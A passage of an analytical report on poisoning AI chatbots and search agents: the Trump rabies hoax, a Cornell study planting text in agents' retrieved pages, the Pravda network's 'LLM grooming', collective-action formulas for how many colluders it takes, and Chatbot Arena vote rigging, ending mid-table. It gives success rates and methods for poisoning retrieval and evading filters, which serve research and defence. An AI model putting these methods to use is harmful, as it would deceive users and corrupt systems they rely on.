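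In June the story grew to include President Trump. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump died on Sunday 7 June from a bite by Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. According to the post, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended the bite as a source of superpowers, citing an article he had written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet.

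Hardly any human reader would have believed this, but a website called WKNA49, which looked like a local broadcaster in West Virginia, published the story as news. Its version, which Tom's Guide quotes, left out the crayon and the colouring sheet, described the article as "literature Kennedy produced during his youth" and attributed the information to "sources familiar with the situation". Paraphrasing had a similar effect on the poisoned pages in Graf and colleagues' experiment. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), which follows Futurism, WKNA49 was a fake news site that seemed to run largely on AI. It may therefore have published the hoax without anyone there deciding to.

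On 25 June Futurism reported that Search Assist was presenting the story as fact. Its screenshot shows the question "when did trump die of rabies" and an answer that dates the death to 7 June, describes the circumstances and cites wkna49.com and abcnews.com. The ABC News article was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump. DuckDuckGo responded that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The company fixed the result and planned further updates. By the next day, IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) was describing the error as brief.

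The question in the screenshot was leading. Trump is one of the most written-about people alive, but almost nobody except the hoaxers had written about him dying of rabies. Those words were therefore a data void, and a search for them could find only the hoax itself and true stories about other people with rabies. Gray writes that the false answer also appeared when users simply asked whether the president was dead. That would be a much worse failure, because many accurate pages bear on that question, but the screenshot doesn't show it.

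Tom's Guide instead calls WKNA49 an official news channel and reports that DuckDuckGo's AI took the claim from Reddit. The story did come from Reddit, but the links in the AI's answer suggest that the model got it from WKNA49, so deleting the Reddit posts would not have removed the error.

### Why the evidence points to retrieval

Several accounts of the hoax blamed training or left open whether it was the cause. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the cause as "poisoned training or input data". Gray writes that the model "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts. The IBTimes UK headline, which refers to poisoned search results, is more accurate.

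The dates alone make it very unlikely that the hoax came from a model's training. The invented death was on 7 June, and Futurism reported the answer 18 days later. DuckDuckGo doesn't build its own large models, and Dellinger lists the ones it used as products of Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. To get the hoax into a model's weights, one of those companies would have had to collect the text, train on it and release the new model, and DuckDuckGo would have had to adopt it, all in 18 days.

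The citations are also consistent with retrieval. One link led to a page with the same story, and the other led to the sort of page a search for "rabies" and "die" would return. DuckDuckGo also fixed the answer within days, as one would expect if the problem lay in the search results. The quick fix proves little by itself, because a company can also block an answer that a model learned in training.

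People had confused poisoned training data with poisoned search results before. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2026) discussed a stunt in which the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search to call him a great eater of hot dogs. An answer from a search tool is more likely to have come from a search than from training. One reader commented that he had tried something similar and that the chatbots favored text they had looked up over what was in their weights. His test was informal, and a model may still abandon claims from such text when challenged, as Slocum and colleagues' models often did with false facts in their instructions.

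### The same few pages for many questions

The rabies hoax was one answer on one search engine. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tried to measure how often planted text succeeds. They studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and then write a report with citations. The agents' searches on a subject often led back to the same pages, so a bad page was less likely to be lost among dozens of good ones.

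The researchers put 176 questions to three open systems, named STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions came in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a service, antivirus software and local restaurants. For each page they calculated

recurrence = (questions in the group for which the agent retrieved the page) / (questions in the group)

User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and more than half of it was on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 product comparisons. These figures are probably higher than they would be for questions in general, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that people consult forums about.

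They then simulated an attack. Posting false recommendations on the live web would have misled real people, so their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent. It added a sentence of about 13 words, promoting an invented product or business, to the snippet of one page that had come up often. If the search didn't return that page, the agent never saw the sentence. The overall success rate is therefore a product of two others:

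P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention if returned)

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report mentioned the invented name, if returned | Report mentioned the invented name, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's abstract reports the middle column, 38% to 51%, as a rate of citation without stating the condition. The last column better indicates what users would see. In one example, a report on Mexican food in Austin recommended an invented restaurant alongside real ones and linked to a Reddit thread as its source.

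In a separate test that bears on dilution, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, so the planted text was at most 4% of what the agent retrieved. With three altered threads per subject, the invented name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which the search had returned an altered thread, compared with 42% to 62% for three altered snippets. The extra honest text seems to have weakened the effect a little, though the planted passages were also ten times longer than in the snippet test. But an agent reads only a handful of passages, and one altered passage can be enough to put the invented name in its report.

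Results varied by subject. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency got into 30% at most. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. With about 16 questions in each group, some of this difference could be chance. Questions about food supplements almost never brought up a page worth altering, apparently because health websites dominated the results. But in a later run with 460 questions taken from supplement forums, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

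All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, and no moderator had a chance to delete the planted text. The researchers couldn't intercept searches inside commercial agents, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the study as a finding about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which goes well beyond what the researchers tested.

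The simulated attacker also had an easy task, because the study didn't test a claim that other retrieved pages contradicted. A chatbot can add an invented restaurant to a list without removing a real one, and no website says that the invented restaurant is bad. But the Tarnwick bridge has only one opening year, so the false date would have to replace the true one if the search also returned a page that gave it as 1931.

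### Companies that seed forums

Companies have been trying to influence chatbots' answers through forums, and governments have the same incentive. Marketers call the general practice AI-engine optimisation. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that it might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. Some cases are fairly clear, though. A company that invents satisfied customers is deceiving people, which isn't true of a company that describes its product plainly on its own website for chatbots to find.

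404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI search. One moderator later described to 404 Media a post that looked like an ordinary request for advice about cholesterol, with screenshots from an app for tracking doses. The poster added a link to the app once people had replied. The moderator believed that the app's makers were behind the thread and had used bots for some of the comments, but this was not proven. That uncertainty helps explain why moderators end up banning whole subjects instead of judging each post. The ban also prevents honest users from starting discussions about peptides.

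Misleading material also appears outside forums. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described AI search answers that drew on a fake study a company had posted about its own medical product, and others that repeated sponsored financial content.

Reddit told Gray that it bans accounts, relies on moderators and uses language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour. It credited recent improvements with blocking 23 million views of spam a day, catching about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and reducing users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures don't show how well chatbots are protected, because they don't include how much Reddit misses. Reddit's policy forbids AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, which seems to allow jokes that people write themselves. Gray reported that r/poisonai had 46,000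 members in August.

Tingwei Zhang, the Cornell study's first author, told 404 Media that a moderator can't reasonably forbid a restaurant recommendation because it might affect a language model. Zhang thought the problem was more for AI companies to solve, since their models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website. 404 Media also mentions a German court's ruling that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews contain, which may soon give AI companies a legal reason to address the problem.

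### What the defences cost

The bluntest defence is to stop agents from using user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran all 176 questions on Co-STORM. Co-STORM then drew on about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the quality of its reports, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers write in their abstract that this defence degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence of that. They explain the small drop by arguing that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and doesn't capture the loss of people's first-hand experience. They may be right, but they didn't measure that loss.

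Blocking those sites would not have stopped the rabies story, because WKNA49 was a website of its own.

A finer filter would remove only suspicious text. Some attacks on retrieval use near-gibberish, which a filter can catch by its high perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. But the planted recommendations were slightly easier to predict than real users' comments, so such a filter would have discarded the real comments first. Even when reversed to flag the more predictable text, three detectors of this kind scored only 0.62 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

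A developer could instead have a language model judge each passage before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that judging only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and judging every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They didn't report how many planted sentences such a judge would catch.

The researchers also looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports. A report with a planted recommendation resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same subject resembled one another. This is a fairly lenient comparison, because those clean reports answered different questions. A user also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with the altered one.

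A search for independent confirmation would probably have exposed the rabies hoax, because news organisations worldwide would have covered a president's death. The search would have to count copies of a story as one source, since r/poisonai and WKNA49 looked like two sources but carried the same story.

DuckDuckGo checks Search Assist partly by hand. In the January podcast, an employee said that staff review very large sets of questions and answers and retest them over time, and that trending topics in particular needed more checks. A fixed set of questions would probably not include one about a death that somebody made up three weeks ago.

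### From search results to training data

Correcting a chatbot's answer doesn't remove the page behind it. DuckDuckGo's fix left it to others to take down WKNA49's article and the Reddit posts, and a crawler that gathers training text can copy whatever remains. The false answer can also spread if a user pastes it into a forum, an automated news site turns it into another article, or a company that trains on users' chats selects the conversation containing it.

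The Cornell study didn't examine training, but it mentions an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia snapshots, so some of those articles very probably entered training data, although the editor wasn't aiming at chatbots. *Anti-AI in the Wild* likewise found machine-made nonsense from tarpits in Common Crawl. Both cases show that planted pages can reach training data, but neither shows a model asserting what was on them.

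In Fordyce's opinion, AI companies will tolerate some poisoned text from communities like r/poisonai because they need human-written text to learn how people talk, and Reddit has a lot of it when it is otherwise in short supply.

A model trained on pages that carry the rabies story would also be trained on an enormous amount of later text about a living president, and on news reports that call the story a hoax. It would more likely learn that there had been a hoax than that Trump was dead. A model is more likely to learn the false date for the Tarnwick bridge, since so little other text would contradict it.

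Someone could check the rabies story fairly easily by turning off search and asking about it in models trained on text from after June 2026.

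## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The Pravda network is a more serious operation than the rabies hoax, which was mostly a joke. It is a group of websites that copies pro-Kremlin material, translates it into dozens of languages and publishes it in enormous quantities. In March 2025 an audit found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Another audit later that year put the figure at 5%. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, and neither audit can show whether a model learned the claims in training.

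### How the network works

VIGINUM, a French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024) traces 193 sites to the same infrastructure. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. Five more, with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names, began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries.

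The sites carry no original articles. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them, often badly. One French page called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but averaged only about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The French site reached the top of Google's results only for narrow, topical searches and didn't appear among the first results for broad searches such as "Russia War".

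The figure usually given for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate based on a 48-hour sample from early 2025. For *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites and scaled up the average of 213 per site to a full year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then gave the result as a total for 2024, as did Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

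The estimate is also rough. More than half of the articles in the sample came from one Serbian-language site, but the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten sampled sites together. Many of the articles are copies of one another, so a developer that removes duplicates might discard a large part of them before training.

### Are chatbots the intended audience?

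The American Sunlight Project proposed that the network publishes for software rather than people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text in bulk so that large language models will absorb and repeat it. The sites had no search box, pictures overlapped the text, and homepages sometimes wouldn't scroll. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers.

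This is good evidence that the operators weren't trying hard to win human readers. The claim that they were trying to reach chatbots is an inference, which the American Sunlight Project presented as one of three possible motives. The others were to saturate the internet, so that people and sites such as Wikipedia would come across the material, and to make claims more believable by repeating them in seemingly separate places. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, suggests that the operators wanted a wider audience and a way around sanctions on Russian media. A contractor paid per article might also build a similar network.

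The American Sunlight Project dated the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and saw the timing as a further clue. But the sites that VIGINUM traced to 2022 already worked the same way.

The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. At a meeting there in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) treats this as a preview of the Pravda network's strategy, but NewsGuard doesn't show that Dougan has any role in the network. VIGINUM attributes the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Dougan's remark is evidence that pro-Kremlin propagandists have thought of the tactic, which makes it more plausible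 that the network's operators have too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the intention to influence models almost certain, but cites nothing from the operators.

### Two audits, 33% and 5%

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each one in three ways. One question was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.6% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in the rest.

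Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern on 22 April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned falsehoods that the press had widely debunked, and five concerned details so obscure that no one had debunked them.

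| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different questions | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The last row shows that the audits roughly agree on how often the network turned up but differ much more on how often chatbots endorsed its claims. The malign questions probably explain part of that difference. They made up a third of NewsGuard's test, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for them, so outsiders can't exclude them from the total. They can't account for all the failures, though. In response to questions that didn't try to get around safeguards, six chatbots explained why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not done, and four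 said that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump.

The results also depend on scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. The choice of chatbots probably affected the results too. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 bad answers in the second audit, so the average depends heavily on which four chatbots were tested. NewsGuard tested ten, including several smaller products, and did not name the worst performers. The companies also had nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's announcement to fix the problems it described.

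Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of questions, using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The complaint about the withheld questions seems fair. The complaint about confusing the answers is too strong, because NewsGuard's rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation. That complaint applies only to the answers with caveats, and NewsGuard didn't say how many there were.

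NewsGuard considers the network a deliberate attack, whatever its exact success rate. An article in Lawfare takes a similar view. It says chatbots sometimes pick up laundered falsehoods by accident, but counts the Pravda network among the direct attempts to corrupt them.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it stands to gain if AI developers believe they need help with unreliable sources. It drew the questions from its own catalogue of false claims, and Sadeghi and Blachez's (2025) online summary of their audit invites readers to ask about working with the company. This is a good reason to want the missing breakdowns, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Alyukov and colleagues declared no competing interests and no funding for their study, which grew out of two grant-funded projects on propaganda and disinformation.

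### Data voids and what would tell them apart from grooming

Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists, explain their results better than grooming does. They reasoned that successful grooming would make the network's sites appear in answers of every kind, but all 34 answers that linked to the network came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 such answers out of 160, and the obscure questions produced 20 out of 160. None of the 96 answers about well-known falsehoods linked to the network.

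This evidence helps show where chatbots are vulnerable, but it does little to rule out grooming. Both explanations can be true of the same answer, because "grooming" describes why somebody published the text and "data void" describes why a chatbot used it. A deliberate campaign would also succeed first on subjects with little contrary text. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill many voids without anyone choosing them, and VIGINUM found that the network's French site ranked highly for the kind of narrow search where voids are common.

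Evidence of intent would have to come from the operators, for example in instructions or contracts that mention chatbots. Changes to the sites that help training-data crawlers but not ordinary search engines would also suggest intent. DFRLab says sitemaps helped Common Crawl copy the sites, but search engines use sitemaps too, so they are not evidence of this kind.

An auditor with control over the search results could measure the network's effect by asking the same questions with its pages removed. If the chatbot then repeated the claim from a Russian news agency, the network had made little difference to that answer. This could happen because everything on the network's sites comes from other sources. Neither audit ran this test, so even an answer that matches one of the network's stories may not be a result of the network.

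### Did the models learn it or look it up?

Neither audit separates the effects of training from those of retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, which could search. NewsGuard mentioned both "retrieved data" and the saturation of training data, but its best examples point to retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, so training is an unlikely explanation, as it was for the rabies hoax. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources, and their results might have been evidence about training if NewsGuard had reported them separately and established that those chatbots weren't searching.

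DFRLab looked directly at the training route and found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages equal only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl. The network's share of the text on the subjects it writes about matters more, but DFRLab didn't measure it.

The researchers then gave a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model's training text ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so they couldn't test Pravda articles properly. They got an almost exact copy of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. They got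 no text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Propaganda can therefore get from the web into a model's weights, but large amounts of it can also leave no visible trace. Neither result is much evidence of what a model believes, because a model can recite an article without believing it and can learn a claim from many articles without being able to recite any of them. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is true in the sense that the archive contains propaganda, but this doesn't show that the Pravda network has changed a model's answers.

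A better test would compare models trained before and after the network's pages became common in the archive, with search turned off, on claims that hardly anyone else has published. Translation errors might also help trace a claim to the network. Its sites often write BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil and China, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. If a model gave a false claim together with several such errors, the network would be a likely source.

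At least one developer has not waited for such a test and has removed the Pravda network, along with domains sanctioned under EU law, from the training data of a multilingual model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the model, presents this as the first filter of its kind, as far as its authors know. NewsGuard argues that blocking domains can't solve the problem, because the network keeps adding new ones and the original Russian sources would remain. That is true, but a filter could still remove thousands of extra copies of each claim.

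### The tests of 2026

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which neither of the 2025 audits had done. They tested six chatbots with internet access and four search engines on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. For each falsehood, they asked a neutral question and a leading one, but no malign questions.

The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots corrected the false premise. AI summaries above search results did worse than ordinary search links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and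 DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Chatbots may well have improved a lot between NewsGuard's 2025 figure of 48% and NPR's three-quarters, but dropping the malign questions would have produced a higher figure anyway. NPR was fairly strict, however, about what counted as a debunk. It excluded answers that affirmed the falsehood first and expressed doubts later, such as one about Ukrainian soldiers in France in which Meta AI's doubts came in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were rare, which is a reasonable argument that few users would be misled but a weaker one that the system works.

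The NPR results give some support to the data-void account. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim than in answers that debunked one. Overall, AI answers cited such sites about as often as the search engines listed them.

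### The Talarico video

The clearest recent failure involved a single video rather than a flood of articles. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real former student whose name the video used had denied being the man in it.

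The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The group is separate from the Pravda network, though the network has republished the group's claims. In an earlier analysis, NewsGuard (2025) called Storm-1516 the most prolific of the Russian operations spreading falsehoods about the war in Ukraine.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard tests described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview supported it with links to pages that didn't mention the matter. Within a day, the claim can only have reached the language models through search or other live data, although the Council's article says they "absorbed" the material. This was a common kind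 of data void, because the claim was too new for any reliable outlet to have checked it.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to run the US government's centre on foreign influence, doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The video had a large human audience, and reaching chatbots may have been a side benefit. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning would have suited this case, because on the first morning a chatbot could honestly have said little more.

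A chatbot that examined the video itself might not have done any better. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. The Center found that popular chatbots consistently rejected familiar election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

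### China, Iran and state media in general

Other governments also run campaigns whose material can reach chatbots, though there is even less evidence than for Russia that chatbots are the target. Glassbridge, which Google identified in 2024, is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names. DFRLab found many of its sites in Common Crawl, but the archived pages were empty because the sites use scripts to load their text. Operators designing the sites for language models would presumably have made sure that crawlers could read them. Paid press releases on the same sites were ordinary text and were archived. Llama 3.1 could reproduce one of them almost word for word, a Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of a documentary about the Iraq War.

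In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write for them. According to Ahmed, they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. Ahmed gives no indication that the operatives were targeting chatbots. Still, a false story in a real newspaper would get past a filter that blocks known propaganda sites, and a chatbot that favours established outlets might give it more weight.

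Ordinary state media may have a greater influence than any of these campaigns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, though the count includes articles from some outlets whose governments don't control what they publish. State media supplied up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

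In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. In other countries too, less media freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the country's language. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, they explain that none of their six studies proves the cause on its own, partly because companies don't disclose their training data. Together, the studies make a stronger case for an effect through training than either audit of the Pravda network does.

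Most of this probably isn't data poisoning, because governments controlled their newspapers long before language models existed and mainly wanted to influence people. But a government that censors its press can also prevent people from publishing text that contradicts its own, whereas the Pravda network can only add text.

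## How large a coordinated group must be

A government can pay contractors to fill thousands of web pages, but most people who want to change a chatbot's answers have only their own posts and ratings. The number of people needed depends mostly on how much honest material they have to outweigh. Researchers study part of this question as algorithmic collective action, in which a group of people change the data they supply to a company so that its model behaves as they want.

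### A formula for a group's success

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how far such a group can steer a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Members put a signal into their data, such as an odd symbol in a résumé, and attach the answer they want. They succeed if the model later gives that answer whenever the signal is present. In the corrected version of 2024, the formula is

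S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × K × ξ, with K = ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)

- S is the share of new cases with the signal in which the model gives the group's answer.
- α is the group's share of all the people who supply data, so (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders per member.
- ξ is the share of the outsiders' data that already contains the signal. A rare signal has a small ξ.
- Δ is the lead of the strongest rival answer over the group's answer in ordinary data that contains the signal. It is 1 if all of that data gives the same rival answer.
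- ε measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor, which would have an ε of 0.

For a near-perfect model (ε = 0) and unanimous outsiders (Δ = 1), K is 1. A group with 0.1% of the data has 999 outsiders per member. If the signal appears in one in a million of the outsiders' examples, S is at least 1 − 999 × 0.000001, or 99.9%. If it appears in one in a hundred, the lower bound is about −9, which guarantees nothing.

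The formula gives only a minimum, so a negative result doesn't prove that the group will fail. In the simplest case, though, counting the answers does prove it. Among 100,000 people, the group's 100 members attach their answer to the signal, while about 1,000 outsiders attach a different one. A model that picks the most common answer will therefore give the outsiders' answer.

| Share of outsiders' data with the signal | Group share that guarantees 90% success |
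|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

For a false date, the signal is any mention of when the Tarnwick bridge opened. The comparison is then the same count as in the dilution example, where 101 false passages outweigh 100 true ones.

The theory leaves out how many examples a model needs before it learns anything. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is 0, and the formula implies that one person could succeed in a corpus of any size. Real models need more than that. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, for example, they needed 250 documents.

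### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a small BERT-type language model, which labels text instead of writing it, on 25,000 of them to predict up to ten computing skills. The simulated group inserted a rare symbol every 20 words in its own résumés and changed their skill label. The group consistently controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

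In another version, members couldn't change the labels and could only add the symbol to résumés that already had the target skill. To get the skill onto the model's list of predictions, they needed about 10% of the résumés with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. This didn't reliably make the skill the model's first choice. The group did much better when the researchers randomised some of the labels, which weakened the rival answers. Training the model for longer also helped the group, which fits the formula, because a better model has a smaller ε.

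These results are striking, but the symbol works like a backdoor trigger, and choosing among ten skills is much simpler than answering questions in prose. The later studies of competing groups also used small classifiers or recommendation systems, so they are better evidence of how groups interact than of how many people it would take to mislead a chatbot.

### Groups that get in each other's way

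*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups trying to influence the résumé model. Groups that succeeded almost every time alone could fall to a success rate of about 25% when both acted at once. Some of the drop occurred because both groups used the same symbol for different skills. But two groups with different symbols and different target skills also interfered with each other, because the software that splits text into tokens had converted both unfamiliar symbols into the same token, so the model couldn't tell them apart. One of these groups then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

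Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups. For M groups of equal size that together supply a share A of the data, success at a given signal requires

- A × p > κ if they all want the same answer
- (A/M) × p > κ if they use unrelated signals.

Here p is the share of each group's data that carries the signal, and κ is the resistance from everyone else, with an allowance for error. Groups that agree therefore count as one big group, while groups that attach different answers to the same signal generally cancel each other out. In simulations with four groups that together held 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success was 97% when groups of similar size wanted the same answer and close to zero when each wanted a different one.

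Three groups that planted three different wrong dates for the Tarnwick bridge would therefore split their effect, as scattered honest errors do.

### Fifty colluders among many raters or few

A company that combines ratings can limit a group's influence, but only where honest people also rate the answer. For example, users might score the answer "1913" from 1 to 5 for accuracy. Honest raters give it 2 on average, with roughly equal numbers choosing 1, 2 and 3. Fifty colluders all give it 5.

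| How the company combines the scores | 50 colluders, 950 honest raters | 50 colluders, 20 honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.15 | 4.14 |
| Median (the middle score) | 2 | 5 |
| Mean without the top and bottom tenth | 2.06 | 4.41 |

Among 950 honest raters, 50 colluders make up 5% of the total and raise the mean by only 0.15, because no score can exceed 5. The median doesn't change. Among 20 honest raters, the same 50 colluders make up 71% of the total, and methods meant to resist extreme scores do worse than the plain mean. The colluders alone determine the median, and trimming removes a larger proportion of the honest scores than of the false ones.

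The median isn't always safer than the mean, even when honest raters are in the majority. If honest raters give 300 scores of 1, 350 of 2 and 300 of 3, it takes 351 colluders giving scores of 5 to raise the median to 3, but 475 to raise the mean that far. This example doesn't describe any company's system, since preference tuning doesn't usually average scores this way. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the median is whichever rating the majority gave.

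### Fake accounts and rigged votes

One person with 50 accounts has the same effect on these averages as 50 people. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A limit on ratings per account therefore works only as well as the company's checks on who can open an account.

The best measurements of how many false votes it takes to change a model's ranking come from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Companies have a motive to cheat because a high ranking is valuable publicity.

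Since the site hides the models' names, an attacker has to recognise the right model from its answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple software can do this with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the chosen model seemed to be present:

| Change in rank | Votes cast | Questions asked |
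|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
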